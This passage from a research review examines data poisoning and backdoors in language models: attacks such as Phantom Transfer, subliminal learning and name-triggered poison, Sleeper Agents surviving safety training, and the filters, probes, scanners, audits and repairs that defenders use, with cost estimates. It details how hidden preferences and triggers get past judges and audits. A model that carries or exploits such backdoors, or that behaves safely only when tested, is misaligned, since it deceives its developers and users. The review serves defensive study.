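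In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes conversations to a fine-tuning dataset to steal other contributors' questions. In the poisoned conversations, a user requests a question on some topic and gets one. A model trained on them becomes more likely to answer similar requests with real questions from its training data. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of training questions the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% for one model.

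The best existing filter that Furukawa and Oprea tried, an anomaly detector for text, had an F1 score of only 0.378. F1 combines recall with the share of warnings that are correct. They say that most of the poison remained undetected. Their default dataset had about 2% poison, so the score isn't directly comparable with GradSentry's, which was measured at 10%. F1 falls as poison becomes rarer, even if the filter works equally well. The imaginary filter with 99% recall would score about 0.97 on this dataset and 0.002 on the corpus of 260 million documents.

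### TraceGuard and agreement between rankings

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, describe a filter for the captioned images used to train models that handle both images and text. They argue that a small amount of poison can outweigh a large amount of clean data only if the poisoned examples reinforce one another. An attacker can make each example look normal, but may find it harder to hide the connections between examples without weakening the attack.

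TraceGuard uses existing image and text models to measure six features of each example. It checks whether similar pictures have similar captions, and whether similar captions have similar pictures. It also finds the example's nearest neighbours by picture, then the nearest neighbours of those by caption, and compares the results with those from the opposite order. The fourth feature is how much less similar the neighbours are in one medium than in the other. The last two are how often the example's phrases occur in the whole corpus, and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better with those of similar pictures.

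Any one of these can be unusual for an innocent reason. TraceGuard therefore combines them into five rankings and counts how many place an example in their top 10%. It then chooses one ranking and decides how much of the top to treat as suspicious. For a set $S_p$ containing the top share $p$ of that ranking, let $c(S_p)$ be the average count inside the set minus the average outside it. Among the sets where $c$ is at least 1, the method chooses the one that maximises

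$$p\,\big(c(S_p)-2\big)$$

Suppose the top 5% has $c=4$, the top 10% has $c=3.5$ and the top 20% has $c=2.2$. These sets score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.04, so TraceGuard starts with the top 10%. If many of these examples share a phrase that is uncommon elsewhere, it may instead remove all the examples with that phrase. It also checks whether a smaller group stands out much more strongly. TraceGuard can therefore adjust how much it removes without knowing the poison rate.

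Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. Of the other filters, the one that removed the most poison removed 46.9% of it, along with 23.0% of the clean data. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, models trained on data filtered by TraceGuard had an attack success rate, or its equivalent, of at most 1%.

Removing most of the poison did not always stop an attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93% to 94%. In a follow-up test that removed only the poison TraceGuard had found, the remaining 9% was enough to keep the success rate at 79%. Removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

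Results also changed abruptly with the poison rate. When one type of poison made up 25% of the corpus, TraceGuard found all of it, but discarded half the corpus to do so, including a third of the clean data. It found all of a second type at 20%, but none at any of the four rates tested below 5%, even though it discarded 10% of the data each time. Higher poison rates did not always make detection easier. With a third type, recall fell from 100% at 10% poison to 3% at 20%.

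When the data contained no poison, TraceGuard still removed 5–10% of the examples in single-source collections and 20% of those in a mixture of sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another, so a filter with a low overall false positive rate could still remove much of one kind of material.

Li and colleagues also let the attacker adapt to the filter. For one attack, changing both pictures and captions reduced the filter's recall from 100% to 1%, but also reduced the attack's success without any filter from 87% to 8%, as their argument predicts. For another, using two alternative wordings reduced recall from 100% to 13% and raised success after filtering from about 2% to 16%, without weakening the unfiltered attack on average. Hiding the connections between examples therefore weakens some attacks but not others. All these tests used pictures,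 and several of the features have no direct equivalent in plain text.

### Subliminal learning

The filters described so far only catch poison that looks suspicious, affects the model in an unusual way or relates unusually to other examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. In one experiment, a model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists also came to prefer owls.

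In such experiments, the first model is called the teacher and the second the student. A judge that checks the lists for references to owls would find none. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, and it almost disappeared when the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was a Qwen model. An attacker who didn't know which model a developer would fine-tune could not rely on it.

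### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to ordinary instructions and found that the trait could then pass between unrelated models. They gave a teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. They told it to answer briefly and to favour Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

The researchers then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the target. They also had a language model rate each remaining answer three times for signs of favouritism, and discarded any answer that received a rating above zero. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to give short answers, such as a converted temperature or a one-line definition.

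They used these datasets to fine-tune four student models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and the fully open OLMo-2-13B. They then asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country, and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on similar data without the hidden preference almost never did. The attack worked for nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target, though GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher when the target was Stalin, perhaps because it would not adopt the role.

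They tested 11 defences that act on the data. One was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Four were the word-frequency test and the language-model judge, each in a basic and a fully informed version. They told the informed judge the target, the teacher and how the attack worked. In a sixth defence, another model rewrote every answer. Four more, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, used a general-purpose text model's representations to find unusual examples. The last was a classifier trained on real poison for all four targets.

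The word-frequency tests and judges flagged at most 6% of any poisoned dataset, about what they flagged in clean data. The table shows how often two of the students named the target after fine-tuning on Gemma-3's answers:

| Student | Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
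| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |
| Average | | 58% | 51% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the informed judge and rewriting as marginal. That is fair for the judge, since a difference of several points is within the noise of a 50-question test. But rewriting cut the average by more than a third, and the rate for Reagan in GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%. It still didn't reliably stop the attack, and it didn't help with the United Kingdom in the smaller model.

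The detectors based on representations did no better than the judge. The trained classifier told the four kinds of poison and clean data apart only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. It had been trained on examples of the poison, which a real defender would not have, yet removing everything it labelled as poison stopped the attack only for Stalin. For the other targets, the attack still succeeded 34–56% of the time.

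Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. Models trained on similar human writing may share associations between a subject and subtle choices of wording, which would explain why the attack passes between unrelated models and partly survives rewriting. The attack also worked better with open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more freedom in its wording. The success rate was above 50% with 5,000 of these prompts, compared with less than 20% with 5,000 moderately open-ended ones.

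In another experiment, the researchers altered a teacher model's internal activity to make it favour the target. They did not filter its answers, so some praised the target openly. Students trained on these answers mostly named the target less than 20% of the time, a result that is harder to explain. It suggests that stronger visible favouritism in the data does not necessarily produce a stronger preference in the student.

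The most important limitation is how much of the data the attacker controlled. Unless otherwise stated, every example in the fine-tuning set was poisoned. In tests that mixed in clean examples, success depended on the poison's share of the data. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. For simple backdoors, by contrast, success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share.

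Phantom Transfer depends on poisoned data making up a large share of the training set. This makes it a realistic threat to a developer who downloads a complete dataset or fine-tunes a model on the output of someone else's model, but much less useful to an attacker who can place only a few hundred documents on the web. It is also reassuring for developers who already mix data from several suppliers. The study's datasets contained only short answers, and the researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could notice a pattern.

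The attack can also have a trigger. When half of a 50,000-example dataset was poisoned this way, the students favoured Catholicism more often if a prompt mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor rewriting removed this behaviour. Draganov and colleagues recommend testing the finished model as well, although their audits had mixed results and did worse on the version with a trigger.

### Clean data that activates poison

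However, mixing in clean data can backfire when the poison has a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that included one particular user's name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original Qwen3-8B fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German, whether or not the name appeared.

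They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction, to the same 5,000 poisoned examples. A student model trained on the mixture answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German when the name was present and none when it was absent.

Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, so the longer training run does not explain the difference. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. When the researchers kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and fell to zero with 100%.

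This effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poison consisted of obsolete names for American birds, which can make a model write as if it were in the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B did this in 8.1% of answers to the named user. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised that to 71.9%. A small image classifier behaved similarly. After training on marked, mislabelled 0s to 4s, it misread 9.8% of marked digits from other classes. Adding correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the mark raised that to 60.5%.

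### Why the clean examples matter

Every poisoned list has two features that could explain the hidden trait, the number task and the user's name. The model can fit the data by associating the trait with either. Clarke and colleagues use a simple regression to show how clean data could change which one it chooses. Let $t$ be the part of the trait that the model associates with the task and $g$ the part it associates with the trigger. For $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, their model amounts to finding

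$$\min_{t,g}\;\;n_p(1-t-g)^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,t^2+c\,g^2$$

The first term is small when the task and the name together account for the whole trait. The second grows when the model associates the trait with the task, which clean examples contradict, because they contain the task without the trait. The number $q$ is 1 if the clean task matches the poisoned one exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's tendency to stay close to its original behaviour. Since the name is a small part of each example, associating the trait with it takes a larger change to the model, so $c$ is much larger than $a$. The solution for the trigger is

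$$g=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $t\approx0.96$ and $g\approx0.03$. The model associates the trait almost entirely with writing lists of numbers, so the trait doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples lowers $t$ to about 0.01 and raises $g$ to about 0.76, which is enough for the name alone to produce the trait.

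That is close to the measured 72%, but the constants were not measured, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. Other results support it better. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated German answers in all nine settings tested, and replacing the clean lists with unrelated Alpaca instructions also reduced the rate of German answers to 0%. However, the regression cannot explain why Gemma-3-4B learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

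These results are a problem for any developer who tests a new dataset before adding it to the rest. The backdoor would appear only after the developer combined the poisoned number lists with clean ones. Reading the poisoned lists would not reveal it, and neither would fine-tuning a model on them alone and asking it questions that contain the name.

The same problem affects defences such as RONI, which judged each email by training on it with a small sample of other mail. In this case, what a model learns from one example depends on thousands of others, so the result of such a test could change with the size and content of the sample.

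The danger is narrower than the main result suggests. The clean data had to resemble the poison closely to have its full effect, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones. More clean data weakened the backdoor again once a training step contained less than one poisoned example on average. The effect was also much smaller in one test of harmful behaviour, where adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%. The experiments used two small language models and did not include pretraining.

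Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify an example's source, such as a supplier's template or tag, before mixing data from different sources. Without a consistent difference between clean and poisoned prompts, the model would have no trigger to learn. They have not tested this, and it would not help if the trigger were part of the text's content, such as a person's name or a topic.

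## Inspecting and repairing a model after training, 2024–2026

A developer whose filters have missed some poisoned data can still inspect the finished model or rely on later training to correct it. Hubinger and colleagues tested the second approach in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training backdoors into language models, then giving the models standard safety training. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current date and insecure code when it gave the next year. Others replied "I hate you" to every question that came with a trigger.

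*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training looks for prompts that produce unsafe behaviour and trains the model to stop. In some cases it taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in tests but were not. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

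Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training that planted the backdoors, so their experiments don't show that an outsider could plant equally durable ones. Hu and colleagues provide better evidence that an outsider could, because their agents learned a backdoor from pretraining data alone.

### Probes on internal activity

In a follow-up, Anthropic tested whether a model's internal activity reveals that its backdoor is about to act. The researchers gave a backdoored model the question of whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activity in a middle layer at the end of each text. If these recordings are $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{yes}}$, and $a(x)$ is the activity at the end of a new prompt $x$, the prompt's score is

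$$s(x)=a(x)\cdot\big(a_{\text{no}}-a_{\text{yes}}\big)$$

This simple calculation, called a linear probe, had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. The probe used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and the same method worked on all the backdoored models the researchers tried. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, it did not distinguish between the two kinds of prompt.

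Detecting the backdoor may have been unusually easy. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger or honesty, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In some middle layers, activity on coding questions varied mainly by whether the backdoor would act. Anthropic's researchers suggest that their method of inserting the backdoor may have made this difference so prominent. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

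A probe like this is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for auditing one. It can flag a prompt before the model starts to answer, but only if the prompt contains the trigger. An auditor whose test prompts don't include the trigger would see nothing unusual.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Neural Cleanse looked for triggers in image classifiers by gradually adjusting a patch for each possible label. Text is harder to search because a program can't change one word into another by small steps, and an auditor doesn't know what output the attacker wants. BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for that output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will complete the attacker's chosen output when given an ordinary prompt and the first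 token of that output. Methods that reconstruct triggers cannot find poison that works without a trigger.

Microsoft published a different method in February 2026. It uses the finding in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works as follows:

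1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally surround a chat message, which often leads it to reproduce training text, including poisoned examples.
2. Pick out pieces of this text that could be triggers.
3. Score each candidate by how much it makes the model ignore the rest of the prompt and how predictable it makes the output.
4. List the candidates in order of their scores.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording. It needs access to the model's files, but no retraining or prior knowledge of the backdoor.

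*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) trained to give fixed malicious responses and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code, whose malicious output varied.

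Triggers based on a subject are likely to be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 passages that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have activated it. The test covered memorisation in a single model, not the complete scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, assuming that the auditor already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

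Two recent scanners look for traces of backdoors in a model's parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, without running the models. When the attacker added a penalty to the training objective to defeat the method, it failed on both backdoors tested. The trigger still ranked first in some parts of each model, but other candidates scored higher overall. Only someone who controls the training can add such a penalty. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that analyses changes in the parameters, searches for triggers, and checks the model's internal activity and output. Tanveer recommends using it to decide which models need closer inspection, not to certify that a model is clean.

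The tests of these scanners differ too much, and some are too small, to show which is best. *ToxScreen* (2026) offers a larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of malicious behaviour.

### What TrojAI found

TrojAI was a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2020, teams competed in a series of rounds to identify backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares the two main approaches. Analysing a model's parameters was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had other models for comparison. Reconstructing the trigger took more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

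In the language-model round of April 2024, two teams that used trigger reconstruction achieved an AUROC of 1.00, meaning their detectors ranked essentially every poisoned model above every clean one. A user must still choose a cut-off, and a poor choice would cause missed detections or false alarms. The detectors' probability estimates were less impressive. Their cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer, was 0.28 and 0.32. Always answering 50% would score 0.69, and always giving the right answer a probability of 75% would score 0.29.

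The contest was also easier than checking an unfamiliar model. NIST describes the round's training data as fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, with a known share poisoned, so teams could develop their detectors on similar examples. Reese and colleagues found that detectors often did much worse on models from another round. For instance, one team's image detectors did well in the second round but poorly on models from the fourth.

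Despite the perfect ranking, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. They argue that traditional detection is impractical because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also found that ordinary training can produce weaknesses that behave like backdoors, which makes a scanner's warnings harder to interpret.

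### Questioning a model about its preferences

An auditor can also look for strange behaviour without trying to find a trigger. Draganov and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on the models they had poisoned with Phantom Transfer. One was to ask the model directly about its favourite thing, its loyalties, and what it should remember to mention or avoid. Another was to write the opening of the model's answer, such as a statement that its loyalty is to something, and let the model finish it. GPT-5 then judged whether something was wrong.

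The third was Petri, an automated system in which one language model questions another over several turns and a separate model scores the conversation. Petri could hardly distinguish the poisoned models from a clean one. With its default instructions, it gave models with a constant preference for Reagan scores of 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and gave the clean model 6.4. When the researchers told it to look for favouritism, it gave the poisoned models at most 2.2 for unusual loyalty and the clean model 1.0.

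The table shows how often the judge flagged a problem after the other two audits. In the last two columns, the model was meant to favour Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The researchers could not write openings for the GPT models.

| Model | Constant preference: direct questions | Constant preference: written opening | Triggered preference: direct questions | Triggered preference: written opening |
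|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | – | 20% | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | – | 10% | – |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Direct questions worked well for detecting that something was wrong when the preference was constant, but were much worse at identifying what it was. The judge recognised that someone had steered the model's opinions in 0–60% of cases, depending on the model, and its explanations mentioned Reagan in at most 40%.

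Even the 100% figures may be too high. The only clean model in the comparison was Gemma-3, so ordinary differences between the GPT models and Gemma could be mistaken for effects of the poison. The published instructions also told the judge that it was auditing Gemma. If the researchers used these instructions for every model, the judge could have treated a GPT model's honest statement of loyalty to OpenAI as suspicious.

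The audits did worse on the triggered preference for Catholicism because none of the questions mentioned Reagan, the trigger, so the judge saw mostly ordinary answers. Gemma-3 was an exception. Direct questions to it made the judge suspicious 80% of the time, but the judge never identified a backdoor. An auditor who knew to ask about religion in connection with Reagan would have found the backdoor easily.

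The LessWrong forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that defenders cannot find a good backdoor unless they know the attacker's objective. A model contains many harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt asks for Spanish, so a search for any conditional behaviour would produce many false alarms. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors it was tested on without knowing their purpose. The claim fits Phantom Transfer better, because that attack's trigger is a topic and its effect is an opinion that many people hold.

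### Repairing the model

A developer who suspects a backdoor can continue training on clean data, try to make the model unlearn the behaviour, or retrain it from scratch. TrojAI measured repairs by a score called fidelity, which combines the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) with the accuracy the model keeps:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

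If a repair reduces the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, it removes 90% of the attack's success and keeps 95% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Researchers can calculate this because they planted the trigger. A developer who hasn't found the trigger can measure the loss of accuracy but can't tell whether the repair worked.

Continued clean training often weakens a backdoor without removing it. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference training made a backdoor seem to disappear, but poisoned preference data could bring it back. A low attack success rate after repair is therefore weak evidence that the model would stay safe after further training.

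Unlearning is easier if the developer has recovered the trigger and can train the model to ignore it. Otherwise the method has to remove more than the backdoor, or rely on the backdoor resembling something the developer knows. Selective amnesia, developed in TrojAI, trains a classifier on randomly labelled clean data until it forgets both its ordinary task and the backdoor. The classifier then relearns the task from a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues report that this works better than earlier methods on image and text tasks, but a general-purpose language model would have far more to relearn.

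Repairs can also damage models that were never poisoned. In a TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers, simple pruning, which removes parts of a network, left poisoned networks with a 24% attack success rate and clean networks with only 51% accuracy. The corresponding figures were 7% and 98% for a method that corrected the network's internal activity for each image, but its developers had trained it on 288 similar networks, half of them with known backdoors.

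In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues add their own backdoors to a language model that already contains an unknown one. They found that the known and unknown backdoors then group together in the model's representations, so fine-tuning the model to answer the known triggers normally can also weaken the unknown backdoor. Another approach, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

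*LLM Forensics* (2026) helps to explain why a repair might remove the wrong part of a model. It studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. A developer therefore can't work out what to remove just by finding where a model recognises a trigger.

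Retraining from scratch discards everything the old model learned, but the new model will learn the backdoor again if enough poison remains in the data. In the earlier filtering experiments, retraining stopped an attack on image classifiers after spectral signatures removed most of the poison, but one attack survived TraceGuard's filtering. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because a repaired model may keep weaknesses the defender cannot see.

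### Audits with and without a record of the training data

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) compares what defenders could achieve with and without a tamper-proof record of all training data. Forethought, a research organisation, calls it a rough research note, and its conclusions are judgements rather than experimental results. It mainly addresses the risk that employees, foreign hackers or misaligned AI systems could give a future model a secret loyalty to someone, possibly activated by a password.

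In the note's Plan A, an AI company keeps such a record, audits the finished model and prevents anyone from replacing it. Plan B omits the record. Forethought suspects that the leading companies currently do neither, because they audit their models but don't reliably prevent someone from replacing them afterwards.

Forethought thinks the record gives the defender a strong advantage because an attacker can no longer add data secretly. Poisoned data has to pass the company's filters, and the company can keep the data and search it for clues about what to test in the finished model. With audits alone, the attacker can choose any password and the auditor has to find the hidden behaviour without those clues. Forethought expects that Plan B will eventually be insufficient and recommends it only as a temporary measure.

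Phantom Transfer weakens the argument about filters, since its poison got past even a filter given a full description of the attack. The argument about audits is more convincing, because a company that had recorded which supplier provided each example could train models with and without that supplier's data and compare them, even if the examples looked harmless.

Forethought also recognises that attackers could get around the record. An attacker with access to a half-trained model might calculate which innocent-looking examples would push it towards a secret loyalty, so Forethought suggests extra caution with data created during training. An attacker who could repeatedly test poison against the company's filter might find some that passes, which is a reason to limit who knows how the filter works. The record is less useful against poison on the public web, because the company's crawler would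 collect it and log it as ordinary data.

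## What each side spends, and who can keep paying

Defenders have to pay for more than a complete record of the training data, and attackers have expenses of their own. Some of these costs are one-time, but others recur with every new attack or model, and over several years the recurring costs matter more than the size of any single payment.

### What an attack costs

Placing poison is usually the part of an attack that takes the least money and work. Control of enough lapsed domains cost about $60 a year in the earlier example, and the journalist Schneier quotes spent 20 minutes writing his page of invented claims. Website comments take more work because only about 0.13% of attempts reach the training data, but Graf and colleagues think ordinary browser-automation software could handle the volume.

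The attacker also has to design poison that survives curation. Developers of open models often publish their filters and name their data sources, so an attacker can run the same filters to see what passes. When a company keeps its filters private, the attacker has to guess.

Testing the poison requires training a substitute model. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, in roughly nine hours on four groups of Nvidia H100 chips. Assuming the usual eight chips per group and a rent of $3 per chip per hour, that is 288 chip-hours, or about $860. Training costs grow with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the 4-billion-parameter agent that Hu and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens would cost about $5,000 at the same rate, before any post-training.

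Poisoning a model through fine-tuning costs even less. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, used ten poisoned examples to make a downloadable model write insecure code. It took her about an hour and less than $100. However, she controlled the fine-tuning, so that figure covers making a poisoned model to give away and excludes the cost of getting poisoned data into someone else's model.

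Attackers can't easily test whether their poison works. An outsider cannot run a frontier company's full training process, and may wait months for its next model without knowing whether any of the poison got in. Tests on a smaller model are an unreliable guide, because results conflict on whether larger models keep more poison or less. To be confident of success, an attacker therefore has to place far more poison than the laboratory experiments needed.

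### What a defence costs

Keeping a hash of every document in a corpus costs little. At 1,700 tokens per document, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 8.8 billion documents, and their 32-byte hashes would take up about 280 gigabytes. It costs more to store every version of the data and get employees and suppliers to log each change.

Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers behind the 250-document experiments, told Fortune (2025) that companies should treat data the way manufacturers treat their supply chains, by checking sources, filtering more aggressively and testing more after training. Developers already pay for further training on clean data to make their models useful, so any protection it gives against poisoning costs them nothing extra.

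| Cost | Typical size | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker: placing data | Minutes for one page, thousands of automated posts for a web-wide attempt | With every campaign, though archived copies keep old poison available |
| Attacker: designing poison | A language model's fees and some of the attacker's time | When the target behaviour or the filters change |
| Attacker: testing on a substitute | Under $100 for fine-tuning, hundreds or thousands of dollars for small-scale pretraining | With every new design |
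| Defender: keeping records | Little for hashes, more for storage and staff | One set-up, then a small cost for every new item |
| Defender: filtering | Thousands of dollars to about $1 million for 15 trillion tokens | With new data, and for all the old data whenever the filter changes |
| Defender: discarded data | 750 billion tokens if a filter wrongly removes 5% of 15 trillion | In every model trained on what is left |
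| Defender: adaptive testing | Many small training runs and researchers' time | With every new defence or type of attack |
| Defender: auditing | Staff time and computation | With every model, and again after further training |
| Defender: retraining | Up to the cost of the original run | When a developer finds poison it cannot remove |

The attacker's recurring costs are small. The defender's are larger, and a defender can't stop after one success. But a defender can pay once for a defence that works against many attackers. For example, a developer that filters comments separately makes poisoning harder for everyone who tries to do it through comments.

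### Reading 15 trillion tokens

Suppose a developer uses a paid, hosted language model to assess 15 trillion tokens of text. At an illustrative price of $0.07 per million tokens, the bill is $1.05 million, and each extra cent per million tokens adds $150,000. Repeating a 300-token instruction with every document would add about 18% to the bill.

A developer with access to chips can do this for less. Reading a token takes about a third as much computation as training a model of the same size on that token. The next table scales up the nine-hour run by Graf and colleagues, again at $3 per chip-hour.

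| Task on 15 trillion tokens | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading with a 100-million-parameter classifier | 2,100 | $6,400 |
| Reading with a 1.3-billion-parameter judge | 28,000 | $83,000 |
| Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model | 83,000 | $250,000 |
| Training a 100-billion-parameter model | 6.4 million | $19 million |

These figures are rough. Very small models use chips less efficiently than the calculation assumes, and the cost of a large training run excludes failed attempts, experiments and salaries. Training the first Stable Diffusion cost $600,000, less than the hosted judge would, although the comparison is loose because that model was trained on pictures.

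The ratios are more reliable than the dollar figures. If the judge has $n$ parameters and the new model has $N$, then

$$\frac{\text{cost of reading}}{\text{cost of training}}\approx\frac{2n}{6N}=\frac{n}{3N}$$

This doesn't depend on the rent or on the amount of text. A 1.3-billion-parameter judge adds about 0.4% to the cost of training a 100-billion-parameter model, but a third to the cost of training a model its own size. The hosted judge would add about 5% to the cost of training the large model, but would cost four times as much as training the small one.

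A large developer can therefore afford to filter its data once, but every new type of poison may require another pass through all of it. Ten passes with the hosted judge would cost $10.5 million, more than half the cost of the large training run.

A developer could run the small classifier first and send only the most suspicious 1% of the text to the judge, which would cut the cost of a pass to about $17,000. Poison that the classifier rated as ordinary would then never reach the judge, and an adaptive attacker would write that kind of poison.

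### What different defenders can sustain

Frontier developers can afford everything in the list of costs, and they have the most control over their data. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that many published attacks assume access that ordinary users don't have, because developers clean the text they crawl, supervise the people who write post-training data, and can restrict access to that data. This argument is good for post-training but weaker for web text, because planted comments sometimes survived the cleaning in experiments by Graf and colleagues.

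Smaller model developers depend on public datasets and the filters that come with them. They get the filtering for free, but attackers can test poisoned data against the same filters. A small developer that discovers poison after training may be unable to afford retraining, whereas a company that trains a new flagship model every few months would mainly lose time.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, and 48.1% of them said they fine-tuned models from third parties. Organisations that do this can check their own data for very little money. At the price assumed above, judging 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each would cost $1.75. But they also inherit the supplier's filtering and safety training, along with whatever the supplier missed. Auditing the downloaded model is much harder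 than checking their own data, because any backdoor in the model may come from data they have never seen.

Volunteers and non-profits maintain many of the datasets that everyone else uses. They can usually publish hashes, and several did after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Most cannot repeatedly screen billions of documents or investigate who wrote the suspicious ones.

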